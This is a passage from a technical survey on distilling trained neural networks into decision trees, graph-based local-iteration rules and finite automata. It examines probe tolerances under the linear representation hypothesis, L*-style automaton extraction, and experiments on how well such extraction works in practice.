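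|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,800 | 1,422 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 102,400 | 11,378 | 19,800 | 2.0 million |
| 3 | 819,200 | 91,022 | 1.29 million | 1.3 billion |
| 4 | 6.6 million | 730,000 | 63 million | 660 billion |
| 5 | 52 million | 5.8 million | 2.4 billion | 260 trillion |

At d = 100, the lemma guarantees only that the probes reject about a third of the three-literal clauses. The smaller constant raises this to 93%. At d = 1,000, both versions guarantee that the probes reject more than 99.9%, so the guarantee is most useful when there are many variables. The bounds in the table also grow with the square of τB. If τB is 100 instead of 10, every bound is a hundred times larger, and neither version guarantees that the probes reject any three-literal clauses at d = 100. In practice the probes may reject far more than the lemma guarantees, as they did for the small tree.

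### How accurate the probes have to be

On uniform inputs, an AND of k literals is 1 with probability 2^(−k), so its variance is close to 2^(−k). The printed lemma and algorithm allow a mean squared error of up to 2^(−k−2), so a probe has to explain only about three quarters of the variance. That tolerance is too large for the lemma to hold.

The failure already appears for clauses with two literals, where

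x₁ AND x₂ = ¼ − ¼y₁ − ¼y₂ + ¼y₁y₂

If a network's activations are just the constant 1 and the raw inputs y₁, …, y_d, a probe can reproduce everything except the last term, which leaves a mean squared error of 1/16, exactly the printed tolerance. The same is true of every two-literal clause. At d = 1,000 there are 1,998,000 such clauses, but the lemma's bound is only 192,192. The network encodes nothing about any particular pair of variables, so a probe that accepts these clauses does no useful pruning.

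The proof in the paper's appendix uses the stricter condition stated above, a *root-mean-square* error of 2^(−k−2), or a mean squared error of 2^(−2k−4), and the lemma holds under this condition. A clause's own parity accounts for only 4^(−k) of its mean square, so a probe with a looser tolerance than that can miss the parity altogether. Le and Weber restate the lemma with the lenient tolerance, but the theorem does not depend on that tolerance. A probe's running time is polynomial in 1/tolerance, so tightening the tolerance from about 2^(−k) to about 4^(−k) leaves the total time polynomial in 2ʳ.

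It does make the assumption more demanding for real networks, which will encode almost nothing exactly. Boix-Adserà considers an approximate form of the hypothesis more natural and notes that the guarantee could be extended to cover it. A probe would then have to explain about 99.1% of the variance for a three-literal clause and about 99.8% for a five-literal one. High accuracy at predicting whether the clause is true would not be enough, because a five-literal clause is false on 97% of uniform inputs, so a probe that always outputs 0 is 97% accurate but explains none of the variance.

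### Where the factor 2ʳ comes from

Longer clauses take more inputs to probe. A clause with 30 literals is true on about one in a billion uniform inputs, so a probe needs billions of inputs to find even a few that satisfy the clause. The lemma's bound on the number of surviving clauses also grows like 8ᵏ. Phase 1 therefore takes time polynomial in 2^R, where R is the depth at which the search stops.

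If the data are uniform, the search can stop at depth R = log₂(s/ε). A node at that depth receives a fraction 1/2^R of the inputs, and the tree has fewer than s such nodes, so cutting the tree off there changes the answer on at most a fraction s/2^R = ε of inputs. The factor 2^R is about s/ε. For the thin tree with 61 nodes and ε = 0.01, the search can stop at depth 13 instead of 30.

Under another distribution, most of the data may go to the bottom of the tree. If the first 25 tests nearly always come out 0, a tree cut off at depth 13 is useless, and R has to be the full depth r.

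Probing on samples from D makes the clauses that matter for the data true often enough to notice, but the lemma holds only for uniform inputs, where different parities are uncorrelated. As an extreme example, if D produces only the all-0 and all-1 inputs, all 8 × 10¹² clauses made of five unnegated variables are the same function on the data, and one neuron encodes all of them.

Less extreme data can cause the same trouble. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* that if at most q out of M features are present at a time, on the order of q² log M activations are enough for linear probes to recover all the features, up to a small error. The number of features can therefore be exponential in the number of neurons. Suppose that no patient is positive on more than five of 1,000 tests. At most ten of the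 499,500 clauses of the form "xᵢ AND xⱼ" are true for any patient, so a modest network could encode all of them on patient data. On uniform inputs, about a quarter of these clauses are true at once, and the lemma limits how many the network can encode.

Boix-Adserà asks, as an open problem, whether another method can run in time polynomial in r for every distribution. Le and Weber still state the theorem with the factor 2ʳ in 2026.

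### What the assumption demands of a network

The probes run on uniform inputs, so the activations must encode the tree's clauses even on inputs that may look nothing like the data. The binary search for juntas had a similar weakness, but it needed the network's answers to made-up inputs to be right. Here the answers have to match the tree only on the data, because Phase 2 compares trees with the network on samples from D. It is hard to say how often training produces a network that matches the tree only on the data but encodes its clauses more widely.

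The network also has to encode the right features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a probe's accuracy can depend on the way a feature is defined. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes identified black and white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy, but they distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A network that computes a tree could likewise encode its intermediate steps in a form other than the tree's clauses. Many different trees compute the same function, and the network might encode a larger one than the user is looking for.

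Some features don't appear as single directions. The survey lists language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and represent numbers as a spiral. Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis can be tested only for a particular model, layer, feature and set of inputs, and that theorems that assume it, including Boix-Adserà's, don't apply where it fails. But his version of the hypothesis is precise enough to test when the tree is known, because it specifies the features, the inputs and the size of the coefficients.

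A network can encode a feature without using it, and the theorem requires only encoding. If a network encodes the clauses of a tree but computes its answers in some other way, the algorithm still returns the tree, and the tree still predicts the network's answers on data from D. Learning how the network reaches its answers would need further evidence, for example from changing the encoded clauses and observing whether the answers change.

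### Choosing τ and r

The algorithm needs values for τ and the depth of the search, and a user who has only the network knows neither. If τ is too low, the probes can reject a clause of the true tree, and if the depth is too low, the search can stop before it reaches the leaves. Higher values let more clauses through and take longer, but they can't exclude the true tree. The user can therefore start with low values, measure how often the resulting tree disagrees with the network on fresh samples, and double τ or increase the depth until the disagreement is small enough.

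If the disagreement stays large, there may be no small tree that matches the network, or the activations may not encode such a tree's clauses, or they may encode them only with a τ too large for the computation to be practical. Success is easier to interpret, because the tree's accuracy on fresh samples is good evidence whether or not the hypothesis holds. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) treats this as a special case of a general way to study trained networks. It proposes distilling a network into models with a suspected structure to see whether they reproduce its behaviour.

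### Why the hardness results still stand

The previous section's results imply that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can distil *every* network that matches a small tree on its data. The theorem does not contradict this because it covers only networks that satisfy the hypothesis with moderate values of m, τ and B.

The network that computes the OR of 1,000 medical tests doesn't satisfy this condition. Its only activations are the inputs and the OR itself. If a panel of five tests detects every ill patient, the matching tree contains the clause ¬x₁ AND ¬x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the first two tests of the panel. On uniform inputs the OR is almost always 1, so a probe for this clause can use only the raw inputs. Its error is about 1/16, which exceeds the strict tolerance of 1/256 for two-literal clauses, so the search discards the clause and never reaches the rest of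 the panel.

Under the assumption about SAT made by Alekhnovich and colleagues, no polynomial-time method can add the missing clauses to every such network while keeping m, τ and B moderate. Combined with the theorem, such a method would give a polynomial-time algorithm for DT-Construction whenever the hidden tree has depth of order log s, and their hard cases have trees of this kind.

In the reduction from vertex cover, the network matches a small tree on every input, but the tree is deep. If the smallest cover of a graph has 60 points, the tree has a path with at least 60 tests, so 2 to the depth is at least 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. Even if a network encoded all of that tree's clauses, the theorem would not guarantee a fast algorithm, because the NP-hardness result uses a distribution chosen to make the task difficult, not uniform inputs.

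Training sometimes produces the right features. Boix-Adserà cites proofs that, in certain settings, a network trained by gradient descent on a k-junta ends up encoding *every* function of the same k variables, with a τ that depends on k but not on d. Before training, some of these functions need a τ of at least d^(Ω(k)). Every shallow tree is also a junta, so these proofs apply to some trees, but they don't rule out a very large τ for a tree that tests many variables.

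## Other target classes, and chains of distillation from class to class

Trees and juntas are only two possible target classes. Boix-Adserà suggests mapping which classes can be distilled into which others, and using that map to start a theory of which classes are more interpretable.

### Chaining two distillations

To compare classes, we give every model a size, such as the number of nodes in a tree or weights in a network. A class F distils into G *in polynomial time* if a single algorithm (ε, δ)-distils every f in F, using time and samples polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of f.

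This relation is transitive. Suppose that F distils into G and G distils into H. Run the first algorithm on f to get g, and then run the second on g to get h. Wherever h differs from f, either h differs from g or g differs from f, so

P[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ P[h(x) ≠ g(x)] + P[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε₂ + ε₁

Either step may fail, so this holds with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. The errors also add, so an error of 0.5% at each step gives a final error of at most 1%. The total time stays polynomial because the first algorithm can't output a g larger than its own running time.

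Boix-Adserà states the result with both steps using the same samples. His short proof doesn't justify this, because the guarantee for the second step covers only models that don't depend on the samples, and g depends on them. Using fresh samples for the second step fixes the problem and at most doubles the number needed.

Agnostic distillation is not transitive. For a counterexample, let F be all neural networks, let G contain only the constant function 0, and let H be the decision trees with at most s nodes. Both steps of the chain are easy, since G has only one member to choose and that member is also a tree with one node. If the relation were transitive, some polynomial-time algorithm would agnostically distil networks into trees in H. When a network matches a tree in H on its data, the best tree has no error, so the algorithm would have to find an accurate one. The result of Alekhnovich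 and colleagues rules this out unless SAT has far faster algorithms than any known.

A chain works if the first step is ordinary distillation and the second is agnostic. The final model's error is then at most 2ε₁ + ε₂ above that of the best member of H. The first error counts twice because g replaces f both when the algorithm searches for the best member of H and when we measure the result.

### The links so far

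The algorithms in the earlier sections give these links:

| Source class | Target class | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| networks that compute a k-junta | k-juntas, as a list of variables and a truth table | polynomial in d and 2ᵏ |
| k-juntas | trees of depth k with 2ᵏ leaves | polynomial in d and 2ᵏ, with no samples and no error |
| networks that satisfy the linear representation hypothesis for a tree | trees of size s and depth r | polynomial in d, m, s, 2ʳ, τ and B |

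The second link just converts the truth table into a tree. By transitivity, networks that compute a k-junta also distil into trees of depth k.

The third link needs a small correction. Boix-Adserà measures the size of such a network by its number of parameters, d, s and τB, but for arbitrary distributions the link is polynomial only if the size also includes the factor 2ʳ, or if r is of order log s.

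He leaves open where other popular classes belong on this map, such as linear threshold functions, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. But it is easy to show that threshold functions and small trees don't distil into each other. Consider a majority vote over 1,001 variables, on data where half of the inputs have 501 ones and half have 500. Any twenty votes give almost no information about the result, so a tree of depth 20 is right at most about 51% of the time, even with a million leaves. In the other direction, a tree with seven nodes can compute whether x₁ and x₂ differ, but every linear threshold function gets at least one of the four combinations of their values wrong.

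### Graph neural networks as the target

Some computations have a simple description that is not a tree. Le and Weber study algorithms that repeat one small rule across a graph. The graph has p vertices, and each holds one bit:

1. Each vertex starts with a bit from the input.
2. In each of ℓ rounds, every vertex replaces its bit with the output of a decision tree T. The tree can test the vertex's number, the edges of the graph and the current bits.
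3. After the last round, the answer is the bit at vertex p.

They call this a *local-iteration algorithm*. In its basic form, a vertex has access only to its neighbours' bits. A graph neural network works in much the same way, since each vertex holds a list of numbers that every layer updates from the neighbours' lists. The network already contains the loop, so distillation only has to find the rule T. T can also begin by testing the vertex's identifying number, so each vertex can have its own subtree.

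Two rounds are enough to decide whether a path of at most two edges joins vertex 1 to vertex 100 in a graph with 100 vertices. Each middle vertex, from 2 to 99, sets its bit to 1 if it has edges to both vertex 1 and vertex 100. Vertex 100 sets its bit to 1 if it has an edge to vertex 1 or if any middle vertex's bit was 1 after the previous round. Written as a single tree T, this rule has fewer than 800 nodes.

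Without the loop, a decision tree for the same question must be enormous. Le and Weber prove this by counting leaves. A leaf that answers "no" must have ruled out every route, so its path has found the direct edge missing, and at least one edge missing at each of the 98 middle vertices. That takes 99 tests, so at most a fraction 2⁻⁹⁹ of all graphs reach any one such leaf. But the answer is "no" for a fraction ½ · (3/4)⁹⁸ of graphs, so the tree needs at least

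½ · (3/4)⁹⁸ / 2⁻⁹⁹ = (3/2)⁹⁸ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁷

leaves. This bound applies only to trees that are always right. On uniformly random graphs the answer is "no" about three times in 10¹³, so a tree that always answers "yes" is an excellent approximation.

Under another distribution, even an approximately correct tree must be very large. Half of the data are graphs with no direct edge, where a coin toss at each middle vertex decides which one of its two edges to include. The answer for these graphs is "no". The other half are built the same way, but with the missing edge added at one random middle vertex, which changes the answer to "yes". A tree can distinguish a graph from its altered version only by testing the added edge. On the "no" graphs, a tree with L leaves examines at most log₂ L middle vertices on average, because each new one splits the graphs evenly. It therefore misses the added edge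 with probability at least 1 − (log₂ L)/98, and is then wrong about one of the two graphs. Its error is at least half that probability, so an error of 10% or less requires at least 2⁷⁸ leaves, or about 3 × 10²³.

So whether a short description exists can depend on the target class. Finding that description in a trained network is a separate problem, which Le and Weber address by adapting Boix-Adserà's algorithm for trees.

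The first step is to assume that, for every clause b of T, the network's activations linearly encode the final answer of the whole loop when b replaces T as the rule, rather than b itself.

Phase 1 again grows clauses one literal at a time. It starts from the tests that pick out each vertex, and uses linear probes to discard clauses whose loop output the activations don't encode. Phase 2 is harder than before, because on a single input the p vertices follow p different paths through T. The algorithm therefore builds the subtrees for all vertices together. For each combination of clauses S₁, …, S_p, one per vertex, it estimates

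v(S₁, …, S_p) = E[AND_S₁(x) · … · AND_S_p(x) · (2f(x) − 1)]

and uses dynamic programming over these values to choose the subtrees that agree best with the network. With only 100 clauses per vertex, six vertices already give 10¹² combinations. In their experiments, Le and Weber skip this table and estimate agreement by sampling.

Their theorem gives a running time polynomial in

sᵖ, 2^(prℓ), d, m, τ, B, 1/ε and log(1/δ)

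They describe this as efficient only when the numbers of vertices and rounds are fixed and the trees are shallow. The alternative is to unroll the loop into one ordinary tree, whose depth can reach about r^ℓ, and distil that. For p = 6 vertices, depth r = 5 and ℓ = 6 rounds, the exponent prℓ is 180, while r^ℓ is 15,625. With two rounds, prℓ is 60 and r^ℓ is only 25.

Fixing the number of vertices makes the problem much easier. A graph with six vertices has 15 possible edges and six starting bits, or 21 input bits in total. One can run the network on all 2.1 million inputs, whereas 2^(prℓ) is already 2⁷² for trees of depth 2 and six rounds. The theorem is interesting mainly when T also takes further input variables, which Le and Weber allow. They conjecture that exponential growth in p is unavoidable in a setting this general, and suggest that a single rule shared by all vertices might do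 better.

The proof also has two gaps when there is more than one round. First, the probes accept every clause for every vertex except the last, and nothing limits how many survive. For example, a clause from vertex 5's subtree begins with "this vertex is number 5". If that clause is the whole rule, every other vertex's bit becomes 0, including the one that gives the answer. The loop's output is then always 0, which any network encodes with coefficients of zero. Probing the clauses themselves, as in the algorithm for ordinary trees, would fix this. Second, Phase 2 scores combinations of leaves that the vertices reach in the first round, but later rounds test the graph again, so those leaves don't always determine the answer. The separation between loops and trees doesn't depend on this proof, but the running time for finding the loop remains unproven.

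In practice, people distil into structured classes without any guarantee of success. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) trains networks of two-input logic gates to match an ordinary network's softened outputs. Across 20 public data sets, this improved accuracy by up to 15% over training the gates directly, though the benefit varied. The method chooses the gates and wiring by gradient descent, so it isn't guaranteed to find a good circuit when one exists.

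### Finite automata from networks that read strings

The finite automaton is a natural target for models that process sequences. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of finitely many states. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state, and the automaton accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. A recurrent neural network also updates a state after each symbol, but its state is a long list of real numbers.

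The standard extraction method is the L* algorithm, from Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*. It uses membership queries, and also *equivalence queries*, in which the learner proposes an automaton and either learns that it is correct or receives a string on which it is wrong. Neither kind of query is enough by itself for a polynomial-time algorithm. With a network as the source, the steps are:

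1. Keep a list of prefixes, each leading to a different state, and a list of suffixes that tell states apart. Both lists start with only the empty string.
2. Take every prefix, and every prefix extended by one symbol. Run the network on each of these strings followed by each suffix, and record the answers as the string's row.
3. If an extended prefix has a row that no listed prefix has, it leads to a new state. Add it to the prefixes and return to step 2.
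4. Otherwise, build an automaton with one state for each different row.
5. Compare the automaton with the network. If they disagree on some string, use that string to find a new suffix that separates two prefixes the automaton had treated as equivalent, and return to step 2.

Suppose a network accepts exactly the strings of 0s and 1s that never contain two 1s in a row. It accepts the empty string, 0 and 1, so all rows are the same at first, and the algorithm proposes an automaton with one state that accepts everything. The string 11 is a counterexample. After the prefix 1, another 1 leads to rejection, but after the empty string it doesn't, so the algorithm adds the suffix 1. The table then grows to this:

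| String | Network's answer | Answer with 1 added | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | accept | A |
| 0 | accept | accept | A |
| 1 | accept | reject | B |
| 10 | accept | accept | A |
| 11 | reject | reject | C |
| 110 | reject | reject | C |
| 111 | reject | reject | C |

State A means the last symbol was not a 1, B means it was, and C means two 1s have already appeared in a row. This is the correct automaton, and filling in the table took 11 different strings.

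Nobody can answer equivalence queries exactly for a large network. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, showed that random examples can replace them. At the i-th check, the learner draws

(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

random strings from D, in the form that da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use. An automaton with error above ε passes this check with probability at most δ/2ⁱ, and these probabilities add up to at most δ. If the network accepts the same strings as an automaton with N states, each failed check reveals at least one new state, so there are at most N checks. With N = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, they use at most 8,423 random strings in total.

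This is PAC-distillation into finite automata. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a given set of labelled strings is NP-hard in general, so the ability to query the network matters. If no automaton matches the network exactly, any automaton the algorithm returns still has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. But the limit on the number of checks no longer holds, so the algorithm may keep adding states.

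The guarantee depends on D, and random strings can be a poor choice. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used the network's internal state to look for counterexamples. Their method divides the space of states into regions, starting with a single region, and treats the regions as a rough second automaton. When this automaton and the one L* proposes disagree on a string, they run the network on it to see which is wrong. If L*'s automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample, and otherwise they split a region.

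They compared the two kinds of check on networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses mixed with letters, with 400 seconds for each extraction:

| Network | Check | Agreement with the network on training strings | Nesting depth the automaton handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | internal states | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | internal states | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

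GRU and LSTM are two common kinds of recurrent network. Random strings seldom contain deeply nested, balanced parentheses, so an automaton that handles only two levels of nesting can be right on nearly all of them and still be wrong on one training string in eight. The internal search has no corresponding guarantee, since the two automata can agree while both differ from the network.

Extraction can also show what a network has failed to learn. One LSTM correctly classified every string in a training set of 40,000 email addresses and non-addresses, and in a test set of 2,000. Within seconds, Weiss and colleagues found that it also accepted "25.net", which is not an email address. They never extracted a good automaton from this network. After three minutes, L* produced an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance. Extraction worked much better on networks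 that had learned simple languages. In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated automata, it recovered the exact automaton behind the training data.

The same approach works on transformers, which don't update a state symbol by symbol, if their last internal activations serve as the state. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied it to one-layer transformers trained on strings of length 32. For six simple languages, they recovered the exact target in 17 of 18 runs. The transformers didn't learn parity beyond their training length, and on longer strings the machines extracted from them agreed with them only about half the time. Da Silva and Yovine extract grammars that can describe unlimited nesting, using only a model's accept-or-reject decisions. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) formally reduces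 transformers that generate text to automata with numerical weights, but nobody has yet tried the reduction on real models.

### Does the relation measure interpretability?

Boix-Adserà proposes that if F distils into G efficiently, then F is at least as interpretable as G. He reasons that anyone who receives a model from F can convert it into a model from G, so they are no worse off than if they had received a model from G.

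The proposal requires very little agreement about what interpretability is. If people accept that small trees are readable, every class that distils into small trees also has some of that readability. Because distillation is transitive, the same holds for classes that distil into small trees through a chain of other classes. The order also matches the common opinion that trees are more interpretable than networks. Trees distil into networks, because a network can compute each clause with a few neurons, but under the assumptions of the earlier hardness results, networks in general don't distil into trees.

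Other consequences are less natural. For example, a shallow tree and a network that satisfies the linear representation hypothesis for it count as equally interpretable, because each can be converted into the other. Nobody comparing them on paper would say this. It makes sense only if "interpretable" means interpretable to someone with the algorithm and a computer, which may be the right standard for auditors but is not the usual one.

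A tree may also be too large to read. A 20-junta distils into a tree with about a million leaves, and polynomial time permits even larger outputs. The target class can include a size limit, such as 50 nodes, but then each link in a chain has to preserve that limit, and many links no longer hold. Most networks match no tree that small, and the agnostic version, which only requires the best available tree, can't be chained. Koch and colleagues showed that even when a small tree exists, finding one within any constant factor of the smallest size is NP-hard in general. The order can still rank classes, but a class's rank doesn't indicate whether any model in it is short enough for a person to follow.

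A more serious difficulty is that g only has to agree with f on D. Adriaensen and Maene found that transformers trained only on valid strings don't represent the state that an automaton enters once a string has become invalid. An automaton that matches such a model on valid strings doesn't show how the model behaves on the rest. The definition requires success for every D, so a user can repeat the distillation with a broader distribution, as Da Silva and Yovine in effect do. The earlier method they extend treated malformed strings as rejected without running the model on them. For one transformer trained on matching brackets, it gave an automaton with two states. When they ran the model on malformed strings as well, the automaton grew to as many as 53 states, because the transformer accepted some of them. The junta algorithm's output matches the network on every input, so it doesn't need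 to be run again with a broader distribution.

However, no choice of D reveals the network's mechanism, because networks that work in different ways can yield the same tree. Capturing the mechanism would require a stricter relation, under which the internal steps must also correspond.

Users may also disagree with the order, and it doesn't rank every pair of classes. For example, some doctors may prefer a points score and others a flowchart. These are roughly threshold functions and trees, which the order doesn't rank because neither class distils into the other. Boix-Adserà acknowledges that users may still find one of two incomparable classes more interpretable, and that it is less clear how to build a mathematical theory for such cases.

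Barceló and colleagues had proposed a different formal account in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). They rank classes by how hard it is to answer questions about a model's individual decisions, such as the fewest variables that must change to reverse a decision. For a tree, one can check every leaf with the opposite output and count how many of its literals the input violates. The smallest count is the answer. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = x₃ = 0, the small tree from the background section outputs 0, and changing x₃ alone is enough to reverse that. For a network, the same question is NP-hard, because a network can represent any logical formula, and finding the nearest input with output 1 would reveal whether the formula has a solution.

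Barceló and colleagues proved that their questions are strictly easier to answer for a generalisation of decision trees than for multilayer networks, under standard assumptions, and that most of them are also easier for single threshold neurons. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) found the same ranking for the opposite kind of question, how many variables can change without altering the decision. This account can therefore rank threshold functions and trees above networks without converting between them.

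The two accounts are close when distillation is exact. If a network converts into a tree that matches it everywhere, one can answer questions about the network by examining the tree. With approximate distillation, the answers can be wrong. Suppose the network computes the OR of 1,000 medical tests, and the tree uses only a panel of five. A healthy patient's five negative results guarantee the tree's answer but not the network's, because a positive result on any other test would change the network's answer. If only realistic patients count, the five results guarantee the network's answer too, since every ill patient is positive on at least one of the five tests. *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies the complexity of explanations restricted to realistic inputs in this way.

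Ranking classes by which questions can be answered quickly about their models doesn't solve the problem of size either, because a computer can quickly answer such questions about a tree with a million leaves, which no person could read. Which account is better depends on the use. Distillation suits someone who wants to replace the whole model and knows which inputs matter, but someone who wants to contest one decision needs an answer that holds for the original model.

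## Do trained networks meet the assumption? The experiments

The theorem about trees is useful only if training produces networks that encode a tree's clauses. Boix-Adserà tested this on networks that had learned random decision trees and recovered almost all of the trees. Le and Weber ran a similar test for loops on graphs, but it mostly failed, for reasons that may have little to do with the assumption.

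### Recovering random trees

Boix-Adserà generated five random trees over d = 100 binary variables for each depth from 2 to 5. He trained a five-layer network on each tree, using 100,000 uniformly random labelled examples, or a million for trees of depth 5. He then ran his distillation algorithm, fitting each probe on 1,000 inputs and measuring its error on 10,000 others. At each step he kept the k clauses whose probes had the lowest error, whereas the theoretical version accepts any clause whose probe has a squared error below a fixed tolerance.

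| Depth | Clauses kept (k) | Accuracy of the five extracted trees | Average number of probes | Share of all possible probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100% | 2,141 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 10 | 87% for one, 100% for the rest | 4,090 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 50 | 100% | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 74–88% | 6,023 | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69–81% | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 50 | 81–91% | 37,413 | 0.0015% |
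| 5 | 200 | 94–100% | 131,617 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 97–100% | 539,362 | 0.02% |

At depth 5, the algorithm found nearly perfect trees after probing about one in 4,600 of the possible clauses. Luck can't explain this, since even at depth 2 the search has to keep the root variable. Ten one-literal clauses cover only about five of the 100 variables, because a variable and its negation are about equally easy to probe. A random choice would include the root variable about 5% of the time, but the search succeeded on all five networks.

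However, ranking clauses is a weaker test than the theorem's, because some clause always comes first, even if the network encodes none of them well. No level of a depth-5 tree has more than 32 clauses, so k = 50 would be enough if the true clauses always had the lowest errors. But accuracy at k = 50 was only 81–91%, and it rose as k increased, so false clauses must often have ranked ahead of true ones. The networks may have encoded the true clauses imperfectly, or the probes may have been too noisy, since a five-literal clause is true on only about 31 of 1,000 random inputs. Or the networks may have encoded many other functions of the relevant variables equally well, as one would expect from the proofs about trained juntas.

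The results are accuracies and probe counts, and they don't include the errors of individual probes or the sizes of their coefficients. They support ranking by probe error as a way to search, but they don't show that the hypothesis holds exactly or that τB is small enough for the theorem to guarantee a fast search.

### Probing for loops on graphs

Le and Weber used graphs with p = 6 vertices and ℓ = 6 rounds. For each depth from 2 to 5, they gave every vertex its own random tree and trained a five-layer network with 1,000 neurons per layer to compute the result of the whole loop. The network learned the tasks of depth 2 and 3 perfectly, but reached only about 88% accuracy at depth 4 and 79% at depth 5.

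They then fitted a probe for every clause in the true trees, to test whether the activations encoded the loop's output with that clause as the rule. They fitted each probe twice, once with no limit on the coefficients and once with ‖w‖ ≤ 0.001. The last column of the table is a rough benchmark, explained after the table.

| Depth | Clauses | Probe error, no limit | Probe error, ‖w‖ ≤ 0.001 | Best constant guess for ordinary clauses |
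|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 0.206 | 1.935 | 0.179 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.330 | 1.270 | 0.142 |
| 4 | 186 | 0.097 | 0.469 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 378 | 0.060 | 0.218 | 0.064 |

Le and Weber don't label the error measure, but it is almost certainly mean squared error, because they trained the probes on squared error and a misclassification rate could not exceed 1. On that scale, always answering ½ gives an error of 0.25 for any yes-or-no feature, so the probes at depth 3 did worse than a constant answer.

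The smaller errors at depths 4 and 5 are not much better evidence. Most clauses in a deep tree are long and seldom true, so a constant close to 0 predicts them well. For an ordinary clause with k literals on uniform inputs, the best constant has a squared error of 2^(−k)(1 − 2^(−k)). The last column averages this over all the clauses of a full tree. The comparison is rough, because a loop's output is not true exactly as often as the clause itself, but it suggests that the probes explained very little. The tolerance in Le and Weber's algorithm is far stricter, at about 0.002 for the first step and 64 times smaller for each step after that.

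We can learn even less about the network from the errors under the norm limit. A probe whose coefficients are all zero satisfies any limit, and its squared error on a yes-or-no feature is at most 1. An average error of 1.9 therefore means that the fitting procedure stopped far from the best permitted probe. The probes without a limit were trained for only 100 steps, so they may have stopped early too. Le and Weber write that low error under the norm limit would be evidence for the assumption. They didn't find low error, but the probes were fitted too poorly for this to be good evidence against it.

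The full algorithm also did badly:

| Depth | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the extracted loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 74–76% |
| 3 | 100% | 90–91% |
| 4 | 88% | 63–68% |
| 5 | 79% | 66–69% |

PAC-distillation measures agreement with the network rather than with the truth, and by that measure the result at depth 5 is slightly better, at 74–75%. The 90% at depth 3 may be less impressive than it looks, because Le and Weber don't report how often a constant answer would be right, and the accuracy hardly changed between 557 probes and 5,198.

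At depth 2, accuracy was only 75.7% even in the largest search, which probed all 1,734 possible clauses. A later filter kept about 200 of the 289 clauses for each vertex, so it could have removed a true one. But accuracy was almost the same in the smallest search, where the filter left as few as 25 clauses for some vertices, so pruning probably didn't cause the low accuracy. The problem may lie in how the program assembles the trees, since it built only two or three candidates per vertex at this depth.

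### Linear features in larger models

Both tests used small networks whose correct tree was known in advance. In larger models, researchers usually pick a feature that people find meaningful and check whether a linear probe can detect it. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists many features that probes have detected, including the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, truthfulness and political perspective. It also lists failures besides the circles and spirals described earlier. For example, some recurrent networks encode a symbol's position in a sequence in the size of the activations instead of their direction, so the representations form nested layers.

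One finding in the survey could matter for trees. In the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, Merullo and colleagues found linear representations for relations whose members often appear together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but none for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. If clauses behave similarly, those seldom true in the training data would be the least likely to have a linear representation. These include most of the clauses near the bottom of a deep tree.

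Experiments also tend to find the clearest linear features in a model's middle layers, although most of the theory that predicts these features covers only the last layer. This supports Boix-Adserà's decision to probe all of the activations, even though doing so makes m larger.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the claim that every feature is linear is almost certainly false for transformer language models, though there is abundant evidence that some features are approximately linear. The theorem's assumption falls between these two claims. It requires the network to encode every clause of one particular tree, and a single missing clause near the root can hide everything below it.

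Even a probe that works approximately may fall well short of the accuracy the theorem needs. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, a language model known to represent such facts linearly. Their best regularised probe explained about 75% of the variance. The tolerance printed in Boix-Adserà's tree algorithm requires about 86% for a three-literal clause, and his proof needs a stricter tolerance, which requires about 99%.

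### Features that a network encodes but does not use

Emneby and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the model uses the directions that probes find. They gave Llama-2-7B prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and looked at which decade it predicted. Then they replaced the part of the activations along the probe's direction with the corresponding part from a prompt about someone else. If the model uses that direction, its prediction should move towards the other person's decade.

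| Direction | Squared error in predicting birth year (variance 1) | Squared error after the swap, in decades |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with no penalty on coefficients | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Direction chosen for its effect on the output | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The probe with no penalty fitted birth years best, but swapping along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. Swapping along the penalised probe's direction worked nearly as well as swapping along a direction chosen to change the output.

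A short calculation explains the difference. Suppose that the activations have variance σ² along some direction, and that their covariance with the feature is c. With n examples and a penalty λ‖w‖² on the coefficients, the probe's coefficient in that direction is

c / (σ² + λ/n)

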